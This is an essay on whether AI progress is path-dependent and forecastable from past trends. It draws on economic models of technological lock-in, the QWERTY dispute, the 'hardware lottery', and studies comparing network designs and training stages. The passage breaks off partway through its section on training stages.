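# Whether AI progress is path-dependent and cumulative, and whether past trends can forecast it

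## What path-dependent and cumulative progress mean

A process is path-dependent when its earlier course influences where it stands now or where it finally settles. Economists took up the term in the 1980s to explain how a small early advantage could decide which technology a market ended up using, and other social scientists have since applied it to laws, cities and governments. For artificial intelligence, the question is whether the field would reach the same systems, by the same steps and at the same speed, if its history started over with the same physics and mathematics but different luck in who worked on what and which chips were on sale at the time.

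The AI systems that history actually produced mostly share one design. They are neural networks, programs that pass data through layers of simple units joined by connections of different numerical strengths, called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them when the network makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build these systems. Most leading models use an arrangement of layers called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most, such as the words that determine a sentence's meaning. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months. They then refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable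 ones. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). By 2025 the largest training runs had probably used more than 10^26 FLOP. If the history of AI were rerun, it might go differently at any of these points.

Progress is cumulative when each advance adds to a stock of knowledge, tools or hardware that later advances use. Some AI progress is clearly cumulative. Developers train small models on the outputs of stronger ones, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers now routinely use AI tools to write training code and generate training data. But accumulation alone does not determine whether AI would end up in the same place if its history were rerun. Two survey teams that map a coast from opposite ends will have different partial maps along the way but the same map when they finish. A city also grows by accumulation,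 but its centre may stay permanently where someone happened to build the first bridge.

### Where history matters, and for how long

By 2006 the term had become, in the words of Scott Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, "a trendy way to say that history matters". Page, who works on complex systems and political science, wanted something sharper, and began with a bare formula:

x(t+1) = G_t(h_t)

Here h_t is the history up to time t, x(t+1) is the next outcome, and G_t is the rule that determines x(t+1) from h_t. The rule may change over time, and it may give only probabilities. A process shows outcome dependence if what happens next depends on what happened before. It shows equilibrium dependence if the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on the past. A process that cycles forever still has an equilibrium in this sense if the share of time it spends in each condition approaches a fixed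 value.

Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, because if history determines which technology people use in the long run, it must also determine which one they use in some of the years that make up the long run. The reverse does not hold. Page thinks much of the writing on the subject wrongly concludes that the whole future changed course after showing only that one event depended on an earlier one. *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (Page 2005), an earlier version of the essay, makes the formal observation that history can matter at each moment and still make no difference in the long run.

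Page gives examples in which short-run outcomes depend on history but the long-run pattern does not. In early Stuart England, eligible men took turns in elected office, so who held a seat at any time depended on who had held it before, but over the years each man served about equally often. In the American West, the regions that gained people in 1852 depended on where settlers had gone from 1849 to 1851. Page argues that people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California even without the gold strike near Sutter's Mill.

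The example closest to AI is the car. Electric cars outsold gasoline cars at first, and every competing type grew cheaper and more convenient as more people bought it. But drivers could carry gasoline in a can, and most Americans then lived in the countryside, where there was no electric infrastructure. Page concludes that if history were rerun a million times, gasoline would probably win almost every time. This is a judgement that nobody can test by rerunning history, and the same is true of claims about how AI could have developed differently.

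These definitions leave out speed. A field could have a single destination but reach it in thirty years or in ninety, depending on events. Page concedes that when the number of possible states is very large, a process may take so long to reach equilibrium that the equilibrium is useless as a prediction. Outcome dependence alone makes it hard to forecast AI five years ahead, even if every path eventually leads to the same place.

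Page also distinguishes processes in which the order of past events matters from those in which only the set of events matters, which Page calls "phat" dependent (an anagram of "path"). Suppose jurors announce their opinions one at a time. The order matters if each juror gives weight to who spoke first, but not if each considers only how many have said "guilty" so far. Similarly, suppose an AI design needs both fast chips and huge collections of text. It might take the same form whichever came first. Or the chips might come first and engineers might spend ten years fitting their methods to them, so that the field is already committed to those methods when the text becomes available. Order matters only if something builds up in the meantime. In Page's model of a decision maker who approves projects one by one, order can affect the next decision only if the interactions between projects grow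 or fade with time.

If the order of past developments affects later progress, a forecaster needs to know when each one happened, and an inventory of what exists today is not enough. A forecaster who uses a regression on current quantities with no time lags is assuming that order is irrelevant.

### Was the path a mistake?

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence, based on whether the past's influence on the present does any harm.

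First-degree path dependence is harmless. An early action limits later choices and takes effort to undo, but no alternative would have been better. Their most everyday example is a person who parts their hair on the left on a whim and keeps doing so for life. Inherited machinery, language and skills are also examples, so cumulative progress nearly always involves at least first-degree path dependence. In a hypothetical AI example, two software libraries for training networks are equally good, but a popular course happens to teach one of them. Twenty years later, all the field's code depends on that library, and nobody is worse off.

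In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time, so it is regrettable but not an error. Suppose researchers adopt a network design because it performs best in every test they can run, but a design they dropped would have outperformed it if both had been given a thousand times the compute.

Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error in which people knew of a better alternative and had a feasible way to reach it, but failed to adopt it. Suppose every large developer knows that switching to a rival type of chip would save it more than it would spend rewriting its software. Each waits for the others to switch first, although a joint purchasing agreement would be cheap to arrange and would move them all to the new chip.

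Liebowitz and Margolis hold that the first two degrees of path dependence are commonplace, and that writers on the subject keep using the plausibility of those two to support the third. This complaint is central to the long dispute over the QWERTY keyboard. They argue that if nobody organises a switch because organising it costs too much, the switch was not worth making. They are right to warn against comparing real markets with imaginary ones, but their argument also makes avoidable error rare partly by definition, since any obstacle big enough to stop people can be counted as a cost.

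Path dependence can be permanent without being harmful. The two software libraries are a case of equilibrium dependence because the field ends up somewhere different for good, but nothing is lost. So evidence that AI is path-dependent in the strong sense would not show that the field had made a mistake, nor would it necessarily make AI progress harder to forecast. Someone can usually forecast how capable AI will be in 2030 without knowing which of two equally good libraries it will run on. Errors are harder to account for. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that predicting where a second-degree process ends up requires knowing what people wrongly believed along the way, "the history of our ignorance". For a third-degree process, even full knowledge of the starting point and of each option's merits is not enough to predict the outcome.

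### What a forecast needs from the past

Extrapolation is easiest when a few measurable quantities capture everything about the past that affects the next step. Page calls such a process state-dependent. For example, if central banks set interest rates by a fixed rule based only on current inflation, two countries with the same inflation would have the same rate, regardless of how inflation had reached that level. The Ergodic Theorem shows that a process has only one long-run distribution, whatever its history, if it has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and it can get from any state to any other.

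AI does not meet those conditions. Its stock of knowledge grows, so the field does not return to earlier states, and the methods that turn research into results keep changing. AI could still have only one possible long-run outcome. One of Page's model processes, an urn that gains a ball of the opposite colour after every draw, also has unlimited states, yet it approaches an even split whatever its history. The theorem therefore does not determine whether AI has one possible outcome or several, and that question has to be settled with evidence.

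Training compute is the simplest candidate for a quantity that sums up the past. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute rises, and they describe the fall with a scaling law, in its simplest form:

L = E + kC^(-a)

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting data it has not seen. C is training compute. E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, k sets the size of the error that compute can remove, and a sets how fast that removable error shrinks. If a were 0.1, ten times the compute would cut the removable error by about a fifth, and halving that error would take 2^10, or 1,024, times the compute. On a graph with logarithmic axes, L − E against C is a straight line, which is tempting to extend.

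In this formula, past work affects loss only through C, so two developers with the same compute should get the same loss, whatever each did before. But E, k and a come from fitting the curve to a particular network design, trained in a particular way on particular data, and another design may have a different curve. A scaling law therefore forecasts progress along one path and doesn't account for the chance that the field will switch to another.

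Loss is also some way from what people want to know, which is what a model can do. For that, researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty: weak models all score near zero, and within a few years or even months the strong ones all score near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by joining many benchmarks into a capability index, a single score for each model. They assume that

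score = σ(s(θ − d))

where θ is the model's capability, d the benchmark's difficulty, s how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The method then looks for the values that best reproduce 1,324 actual scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models need never have taken the same test, so long as other models link their tests together. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so only differences between scores mean anything. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, publishes a running version based on 41 benchmarks, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

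A time horizon has more natural units. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the evaluation group METR, introduced it as the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals are timed on most of the tasks, a curve is fitted to relate the model's chance of success to the human time, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult the work is, not how long the model can run unattended. A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of the same length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning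 and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ enormously.

A single number leaves out less about a model's capabilities than one might expect. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 across categories, so a model that ranks high in one subject tends to rank high in others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports similar positive correlations across 39 models and 14 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that the capability index alone accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

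General capability doesn't fully explain benchmark scores, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* names the remainder after Anthropic's Claude models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than the general capability index predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on the image benchmark. They take this as weak evidence that developers aim at different things. If so, a developer's history has a small effect on what its models do well.

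These collections span several years in which newer models improved at nearly everything. That alone would make scores rise together and produce high correlations, so the correlations do not show that scores must keep rising together. A number can summarise the performance of today's models well but carry little information about what will change it next. Ho and colleagues say their own simple extrapolation does not account for what drives the trend.

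Even a perfect summary of the present may be compatible with several futures. METR notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can imply very different ceilings. Bengio and colleagues present four OECD scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from a stall to a sharp acceleration, and the OECD considers all four plausible. One historical parallel is passenger aircraft, whose speed climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

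An extrapolation from 1955 would have missed the plateau, but path dependence need not have been the reason. Practical limits stopped the climb, and they would presumably have stopped it at about the same speed in most reruns of history. A forecaster who understood those limits could have predicted the plateau. Under equilibrium dependence, understanding the limits would not be enough, because the early data fit several outcomes and later events determine which one occurs.

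## How an early lead in chips, software or model design can become permanent

Some technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, because engineers fix their faults and schools teach people to use them. A small early lead can then grow until nobody has a reason to choose anything else. The economist Brian Arthur built the standard model of this process, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

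### Two technologies and a queue of buyers

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an old one. People's old machines wear out one at a time, in an order nobody can foresee, and each person whose machine fails must immediately choose A or B and keep it. Half of these people prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology also becomes more useful as more people choose it.

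Douglas Puffert, an economic historian, gives a numerical example of lock-in, a state in which people do better staying with an established technology than leaving it, even if a rival might have been as good or better. When neither of two technologies, A and B, has any users, people get 10 units of benefit from the one they like and 8 from the other. Every ten adoptions of a technology then add 1 unit to the benefit it gives everyone. At first, people choose the one they like. Suppose 80 people have chosen A and 60 have chosen B. Someone who likes B would now get 16 units from either technology (10 + 6 from B, 8 + 8 from A). If the next person picks A, even people who like B get more from A, so everyone chooses A from then on.

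The decisive lead depends on how strong tastes are and how much popularity matters. In the notation of *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement, A takes over when

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of adopters, b_S − a_S is how much more people who prefer B would benefit from B than from A if neither had any users, and s is the benefit each adoption adds. In Puffert's example the threshold is 2/0.1 = 20.

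Until one technology is more than 20 buyers ahead, A's lead rises or falls by one with each buyer, like a running count of heads minus tails. Random-walk mathematics gives A's chance of taking the market from any position and the average wait until one technology wins. The table assumes that buyers who are exactly indifferent follow their taste.

| A's lead | Chance that A takes the market | Average further adoptions until lock-in |
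|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 441 |
| 5 | 62% | 416 |
| 10 | 74% | 341 |
| 15 | 86% | 216 |
| 20 | 98% | 41 |

A forecaster who knew every taste and every benefit could be certain that one technology would win, but at the start could give each only a 50% chance. The chances are equal because the two tastes are equally strong. If the people who prefer A cared twice as much, B would need a lead of more than 40 to convert them, and A would win about two-thirds of the time.

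Arthur calls the things that tip the balance "small events". He does not claim that they are truly random, only that the forecaster does not know them. In this model, the forecaster does not know the order in which adopters arrive.

Wider adoption can also make a technology less attractive. Hydroelectric power, one of Arthur's examples, gets more expensive as it spreads because good dam sites become scarce. In that case, adopters come to prefer the technology that is behind, and the market settles at an even split whatever order they arrive in. So the model produces equilibrium dependence only if adoption raises a technology's benefits and keeps raising them. Arthur notes that if the benefits level off, the two technologies can share the market.

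In Puffert's first example, neither outcome is better overall, since people have different preferences. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, also shows how a market can settle on a technology that is worse for everybody. Suppose all buyers are alike. Technology A is worth 10 units to the first buyer and rises in value by 1 for every ten adoptions, while technology B is worth only 4 but rises by 3. The first buyer picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second buyer, and later buyers keep choosing it for the same reason. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19 units, whereas B would be worth 31 if everyone had chosen it. Since nobody has, B is still worth 4, and the next buyer would need a subsidy of more than 15 units to choose it.

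Liebowitz and Margolis reply that a firm that owned B could sell it below cost to the first buyers and recover the money later, when B had become the better product. This can't happen in Arthur's model, because nobody owns either technology. For AI, the argument is stronger against lock-in to a chip than against lock-in to a network design. A chip maker can accept early losses on a promising chip, but anyone can copy a published design, so a firm that paid others to adopt one would struggle to earn the money back. It would have a better chance of recovering its investment if it kept the design secret and used it alone.

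### How soon a forecaster can call the result

Many contests end in a split rather than a monopoly. A simpler model, the Pólya urn, shows how history can determine the split. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. In each round, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

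Red-red-blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. Red-blue-red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12, as is the probability of blue-red-red. The probability of exactly two reds in three draws is therefore 1/4. Three reds have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, which is also 1/4, as are the probabilities of one red and of none. For any number of draws, every possible count of reds is equally likely. The share of red balls eventually settles, but at the start it is as likely to settle near 5% as near 50% or 95%.

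Since the order of draws makes no difference, this is what Page calls "phat" dependence, and a forecaster needs to know only how many balls of each colour the urn now holds. Suppose there are 70 red and 30 blue. The expected final share of red is 0.70, with a standard deviation of

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 101) ≈ 0.046

The share will very probably end up between 0.6 and 0.8, however many more balls anyone draws. When the urn held one ball of each colour, the standard deviation of the final share was 0.29. The first draw from that urn moves the share by 17 percentage points, while a draw from an urn of 100 balls moves it by less than one point.

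Predictions are therefore useless early on and good later, though not because anyone has found out which colour is better. The later predictions depend on the drawing rule staying the same, and would no longer hold if someone added a bucket of blue balls.

### The keyboard dispute

The best-known claim of real lock-in concerns the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) writes that the keyboard's inventors arranged the letters partly to stop an early typewriter from jamming, a problem that soon disappeared along with that machine. Typing schools and manuals then happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which led new typists to learn QWERTY too. When August Dvorak introduced a supposedly much faster layout in the 1930s, few typists wanted to learn a keyboard that offices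 rarely had. David repeated a claim that a typist who switched to Dvorak would recover the cost of retraining within ten days of starting.

Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the evidence that the Dvorak keyboard is superior. *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version of their case published in *Reason*, says that "the evidence has been cooked". They showed that the famous experiments were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that found an advantage for Dvorak of 2 to 6% at most. Other experiments, which they considered sounder, implied that retraining would never pay for itself.

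Puffert thinks Liebowitz and Margolis were right on this point but did not refute the other half of David's story. They did not address the typing schools, and although they argued that typewriter makers could have trained typists on other layouts, they gave no evidence that the makers did so in the years when QWERTY took over. Puffert also cites the ergonomist Donald Norman, who puts QWERTY's disadvantage higher, at about 10%.

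Newer criticism questions whether QWERTY became dominant by accident. Kay argues in *QWERTY and the search for optimality* that QWERTY was a product of creative design and part of a highly efficient system. Galbraith and Kay (2025) add in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that earlier writers had ignored the inventors' competitive and intellectual property strategies. If they are right, the typing schools may have spread a layout that suited the machines of its day. That would not explain why machines that cannot jam still use it. Historical events probably did determine which keyboard people use, but the loss from using it is probably small.

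Britain's coal wagons, which Puffert also describes, are a better example of costly lock-in. The wagons were small and antiquated, and one historian estimates that replacing them would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. But the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and the collieries that owned many of them had legal rights to keep using them. The wagons weren't replaced until the government nationalised the railways and the coal mines after the Second World War.

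David listed three conditions that make a technology hard to abandon. Its parts must work together, a common standard must save money, and people must have made investments that they cannot easily undo. Computing for AI seems to meet all three. Chips, programming tools and network designs have to work together, developers gain from sharing tools, and a data centre full of one company's chips is an expensive investment that is hard to undo.

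### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, coined the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The main example is neural networks. According to Hooker, researchers invented backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust a network's weights, in 1963, reinvented it in 1976 and 1988, and combined it with a network design for images in 1989. Yet the field as a whole took about three more decades to accept deep networks, those with many layers, as a promising direction.

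Hooker attributes most of the delay to chips. Training a neural network mostly involves multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. This takes a huge number of small multiplications and additions, most of which can happen at the same time. Ordinary processors (CPUs) can follow complicated instructions, but they work more or less in sequence and fetch data through a narrow channel. Graphics processing units (GPUs), developed for video games and film, do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

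The turning point was AlexNet, a neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest in recognising objects in photographs, with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any rival's. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, point out that its design was nearly identical to that of LeNet, a network from 1989. AlexNet had eight hidden layers and 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with LeNet's three layers and 10,000 numbers, because its makers could train it on graphics cards. Since the design hardly changed, the comparison is unusually good evidence that better chips transformed the results, although ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs were also new.

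Neural networks had fallen out of favour by the early 2000s. In a Pólya urn model, each approach attracts new papers in proportion to its existing share. Such a model, fitted to that decade's research papers, would have forecast a small and steady share for neural networks. It would have missed a boost from outside the field. Gamers had already paid to make graphics chips fast and cheap, so neural networks could catch up without first winning over AI researchers. Puffert describes something similar in nuclear power. Cold War governments wanted civilian reactors quickly, so engineers adapted a design from submarines. The experience they gained with it made it the sensible choice for later reactors, and it became dominant. Economic historians still argue about whether another design would have been better after as much development.

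Software adds to the effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students had to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suited the logical rules most researchers were then writing but made neural networks tedious to program. Today's software favors neural networks instead. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, two Google DeepMind engineers writing for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, call matrix multiplication "the de facto currency of AI". Researchers who can express a method as a chain of matrix multiplications can use software developed over decades. Otherwise, somebody has to write the tools first.

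The transformer takes full advantage of chips that do arithmetic in parallel. Earlier networks for text were recurrent. They read a passage one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the one before. During training, a transformer processes all the words of a passage together, comparing each with the others through large matrix multiplications, but it does more arithmetic on long texts. As Koch and Peterson note, a recurrent network's work grows in proportion to the length of the text, while a transformer's grows with the square of the length, so a text twice as long takes four times as many comparisons. This trade-off would have been less favorable on chips that were less efficient at parallel arithmetic.

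Chip makers have good reason to keep building for model designs that are already popular. Hooker wrote in 2020 that a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to produce, and that it paid off only if people used it for more than three years. Designs that don't suit existing chips therefore stay slow, and few people use them while they are slow. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, which were designed to handle rotated objects better than standard image networks do. They run reasonably well on CPUs, but their performance collapses on GPUs and Google's AI chips.

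*Should attention be all we need?*, by Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), offers spiking networks as another candidate. Like nerve cells, their units send signals only when their inputs change, which uses much less energy. Researchers have proposed them since the 1990s, but few have adopted them, largely because they are hard to run on standard chips. However, the paper also shows that hardware does not explain every idea's unpopularity. Biological nerve cells transform each input before adding the inputs together. Programmers could often copy this by changing a single line of code, with no new chip, yet hardly anyone has done so.

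Chips also change. In 2020, two techniques for shrinking neural networks worked poorly on existing hardware, but Hooker expected the next few generations of chips to fix this because so many customers wanted it. The first chips suited to one of the techniques were already on sale. Chipmakers can add support for an idea close to the mainstream later, so the hardware lottery does much more harm to ideas that would need a chip nobody is asking for.

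The history of LISP is the best evidence that such a lead need not last. In the 1980s logic-based AI had the languages, the students and special-purpose computers such as the Connection Machine. Its lead in software and hardware lasted for decades and then disappeared. A plausible reason, based on Arthur's model, is that lock-in holds only while further adoption keeps adding benefits and no outsider is paying to improve the alternative. By the 2000s, video game players who wanted better graphics were funding the development of GPUs, which neural networks later used.

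### Has AI research narrowed?

If researchers are locked in, they should be exploring fewer alternatives than they used to. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for this in 1.84 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv by August 2020. They identified the AI papers by category and vocabulary, and used an algorithm to sort the words of the abstracts into 557 usable topics. They measured diversity by how evenly papers were spread over topics, how different the topics were, and a combination of both.

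On the measures that account for how papers were spread across topics, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017. The measure based only on differences between topics levelled off earlier in most versions. When Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with other ways of selecting papers and topics, they got broadly similar results, with some signs of decline. Research may have become more diverse early in the deep learning boom partly because their topics include applications as well as methods. By this standard, a field can look diverse even if everyone uses the same kind of network, as long as they apply it to different problems, such as pandemics and advertising.

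Companies' research seemed narrower than that of other institutions. In random samples of 1,000 papers each, papers with company authors scored lower on every measure of breadth. The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them in 18 versions of a regression that adjusted for how much each published. The gap between companies and the rest was clearly larger than chance would explain in only five versions, though companies were narrower in all five. Some of the narrowest organisations were famous universities, including MIT and Stanford.

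Koch and Peterson counted methods instead of topics and found a starker result. They estimated how often AI researchers published on each of several methods from 1993 to 2018. The number of papers on deep learning rose sharply in 2013. The number on the other methods stayed about the same while the field grew, so their share shrank.

Koch and Peterson used interviews and archives to trace part of the cause to benchmarks. In the 1980s the US government, disappointed by years of grand promises, pushed the field towards measurable progress on set tasks. In time, a top score became the main proof that a paper mattered, and the safest way to get one is to make a small improvement to the current best system. Researchers also changed how they reported results. They used to plot accuracy against the number of training examples, which gave credit to methods that learned from little data. Later papers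 mostly printed a table of accuracy alone, which favoured bigger networks and datasets because they raise accuracy. Koch and other researchers had earlier found that companies and elite universities produce most of the benchmarks the field uses.

Benchmarks can lock a field in even when every chip handles every task equally well, because they set in advance what counts as better. They also make it easy for a newcomer to win. AlexNet came from an unfashionable school of thought, but its score in a single contest was enough to win the argument. Benchmarks hold back ideas that need years of work before they score well, or whose merits the score doesn't measure.

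Neither study can show that the narrowing of research is a mistake, because work on rival approaches should also dwindle if deep learning is simply the right one. Chemists, for example, stopped publishing on phlogiston once the theory was discredited.

### Other designs, similar results

A more direct test is to train a rival design at the same scale and compare the results. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) does this for xLSTM, a redesign of the LSTM, an older recurrent network that scaled less well than the transformer. xLSTM carries a running summary of the text forward instead of comparing every word with every other, as a transformer does, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

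The study compared 292 transformers with 380 xLSTMs, all trained on the same collection of web documents. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers counted each design's operations in detail, because the usual shortcut for estimating training compute leaves out the operations used for attention. At every compute budget in the study, the best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best transformer. As texts got longer, the best transformer for a given budget became smaller, because comparisons between words used more of the compute. The best size for an xLSTM hardly changed.

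Their most interesting result for path dependence is how similar the two architectures were. When Beck and colleagues plotted loss against size for the best model at each compute budget, transformers and xLSTMs fell close to a single line. A transformer and an xLSTM of equal size were about equally good when each was trained with the amount of data that suited it best. The xLSTM did better for the same total compute because it needed less compute to link words, which left more for a bigger model.

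There are reasons to discount xLSTM's win. Some of the researchers had helped develop xLSTM, and they trained both designs with a recipe adapted from xLSTM's own. The transformers followed the design of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, which developers have since improved on. The largest run used 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of what the biggest training runs had probably used by 2025. Loss is also only a rough guide to particular skills, such as finding one detail in a long document. The shared line is less suspect because it favours neither design.

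Some developers have already moved partly away from the transformer. AI21's Jamba (2024), Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) and IBM's Granite 4.0 (2025) are hybrids, which keep a minority of attention layers and replace the rest with layers that keep a running summary of the text and need less computation. Some of these replacements are state-space models, a family of designs with the same advantage as xLSTM on long texts. These developers were not locked in to the transformer, since they could replace most of its attention layers. Switching seems practical as long as the new parts run on the same chips and software.

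Repeated discovery also suggests that the path matters less than it might seem. If several people find an idea independently, it would probably turn up in most reruns of history. Backpropagation is one such idea, and Hooker's three dates for it span 25 years. Some of the basic ideas of computing were also found more than once. Charles Babbage designed a programmable machine in 1837 but could not get parts made precisely enough, and no one continued the work after he died in 1871. About a century after his design, others rediscovered modifiable programs and conditional branching, once the electronics existed to make them work. Rediscoveries over such long periods are weaker evidence than simultaneous discoveries would be, but they still fit a pattern in which hardware determines when an idea succeeds more than whether it ever does.

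The use of graphics chips for AI may also be less of an accident than it looks. Researchers already argued in the 1980s that neural networks would need massively parallel machines, since the brain seems to be one. Several groups built special chips for neural networks, but these projects failed because the chips cost too much and had no mass market. Without video games, someone would probably have succeeded eventually, though perhaps ten or twenty years later.

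### Better, or better suited to the chips?

Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg, writing for SIGARCH, give two possible explanations for deep learning's dominance. One is that it won on merit, because it kept improving as people gave it more compute. The other is that everyone has optimised for the same machines for so long that nobody would notice a better idea that needed different machines.

Much of the evidence cited is consistent both with an early lead locking in a design and with that design simply being better. According to Fishman and Hancox-Li, transformers held the top places in most language benchmarks by 2022, and in image recognition as well. But all the competitors used similar chips, so the rankings can't separate a better design from one that better suits those chips. Research would narrow toward the leading design in either case, so the narrowing can't show that the field made a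 mistake.

Two kinds of experiment give better evidence. The first runs the same design on different chips, as was done with capsule networks. If the design performs reasonably well on a CPU but very badly on a GPU, the hardware is holding it back, though this does not show that it would have won on hardware that suited it. The second compares designs at equal numbers of operations instead of equal hours or dollars, which removes any advantage in how fast a particular chip runs each one. If the transformer had won simply because it got more out of each operation, it should do better in that comparison, but it did worse than xLSTM in the study by Beck and colleagues. That result undermines the idea that the transformer is the best possible design, but it is little evidence of why people adopted it in 2017, when xLSTM did not exist.

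The xLSTM in the study can be trained in parallel, so it too suits today's chips, and its result does not show that a design can overcome the hardware lottery. Counting operations is not quite neutral either, because it measures only arithmetic. A design that did little arithmetic but constantly read from memory might score well on this count and still run slowly, or it might run badly on a GPU but well on a chip that nobody has made.

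There is good evidence that chips determined when neural networks took over, and fairly good evidence that the transformer succeeded partly because it suits those chips. Among designs that suit the same chips, the choice seems to have a modest effect on cost and little effect on what a model of a given size can achieve. A forecaster extending a trend in loss can probably ignore which of these designs developers will use in five years, except for the effect on cost.

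There is almost no evidence of how well designs that do not suit today's chips could have performed. A company could build a chip for spiking networks and use it to compare them with transformers, but transformers would still have the advantage of years of tuning by thousands of researchers, which spiking networks have not had. Hooker concedes that it is hard to work out whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and no one has solved this problem since.

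## How earlier training constrains a model and its successors

A model's training history affects its abilities more directly than the choice among network designs that suit today's chips does. Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the weights the previous one produced, so something missing from the first stage can limit what the model learns months later.

Language models typically go through four stages of training. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and mid-training continues this on narrower and better data, such as worked mathematics. In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a much smaller set of good answers. Reinforcement learning comes last and trains the model on answers it writes itself, often to math and programming problems because a computer can check the answers.

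### What each stage passes on

It is hard to trace an ability in a commercial model back to one stage, because the training data are vast and mostly secret. Researchers therefore train small models on data they control. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, did this with chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on games between people, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. A model earned the reward only if every move was right. Results from 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning fitted the formula

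R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C / C₀)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves at the first attempt, L is its loss at the end of pretraining, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. C₀ is a fixed reference amount of compute. A lower L gives a higher R through the function f. The function g is the amount that each tenfold increase in C adds to R. It grows with the number of pretraining tokens T and, more weakly, with the number of parameters N.

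The link between pretraining loss and final score grew stronger as C increased, which suggests that reinforcement learning did not erase the effects of pretraining. The strength of the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.93 at the low end of the compute range to 0.99 at the high end. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model, using 14 copies saved at different points in its pretraining on mathematical text. The formula applies only while scores are still climbing, since no model can solve more than 100% of the puzzles.

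Pretraining also determines which subjects the later stages can improve. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated arithmetic problems set in different stories, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on problems of every length in one story but only very short problems in a second, and varied the number of these short problems. Reinforcement learning then used both stories equally. The models learned to solve longer problems in the second story, even ones with 20 operations, when it made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it made up 0.1% or less.

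Mid-training can prepare a model for reinforcement learning. In another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, models that split a fixed compute budget between the two did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than models that used it all on reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning can also prepare a model. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to solve chains of three to five algebra problems, but only if fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those, the model made no progress, although it could solve each problem separately. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it already had, so this requirement may not be general.

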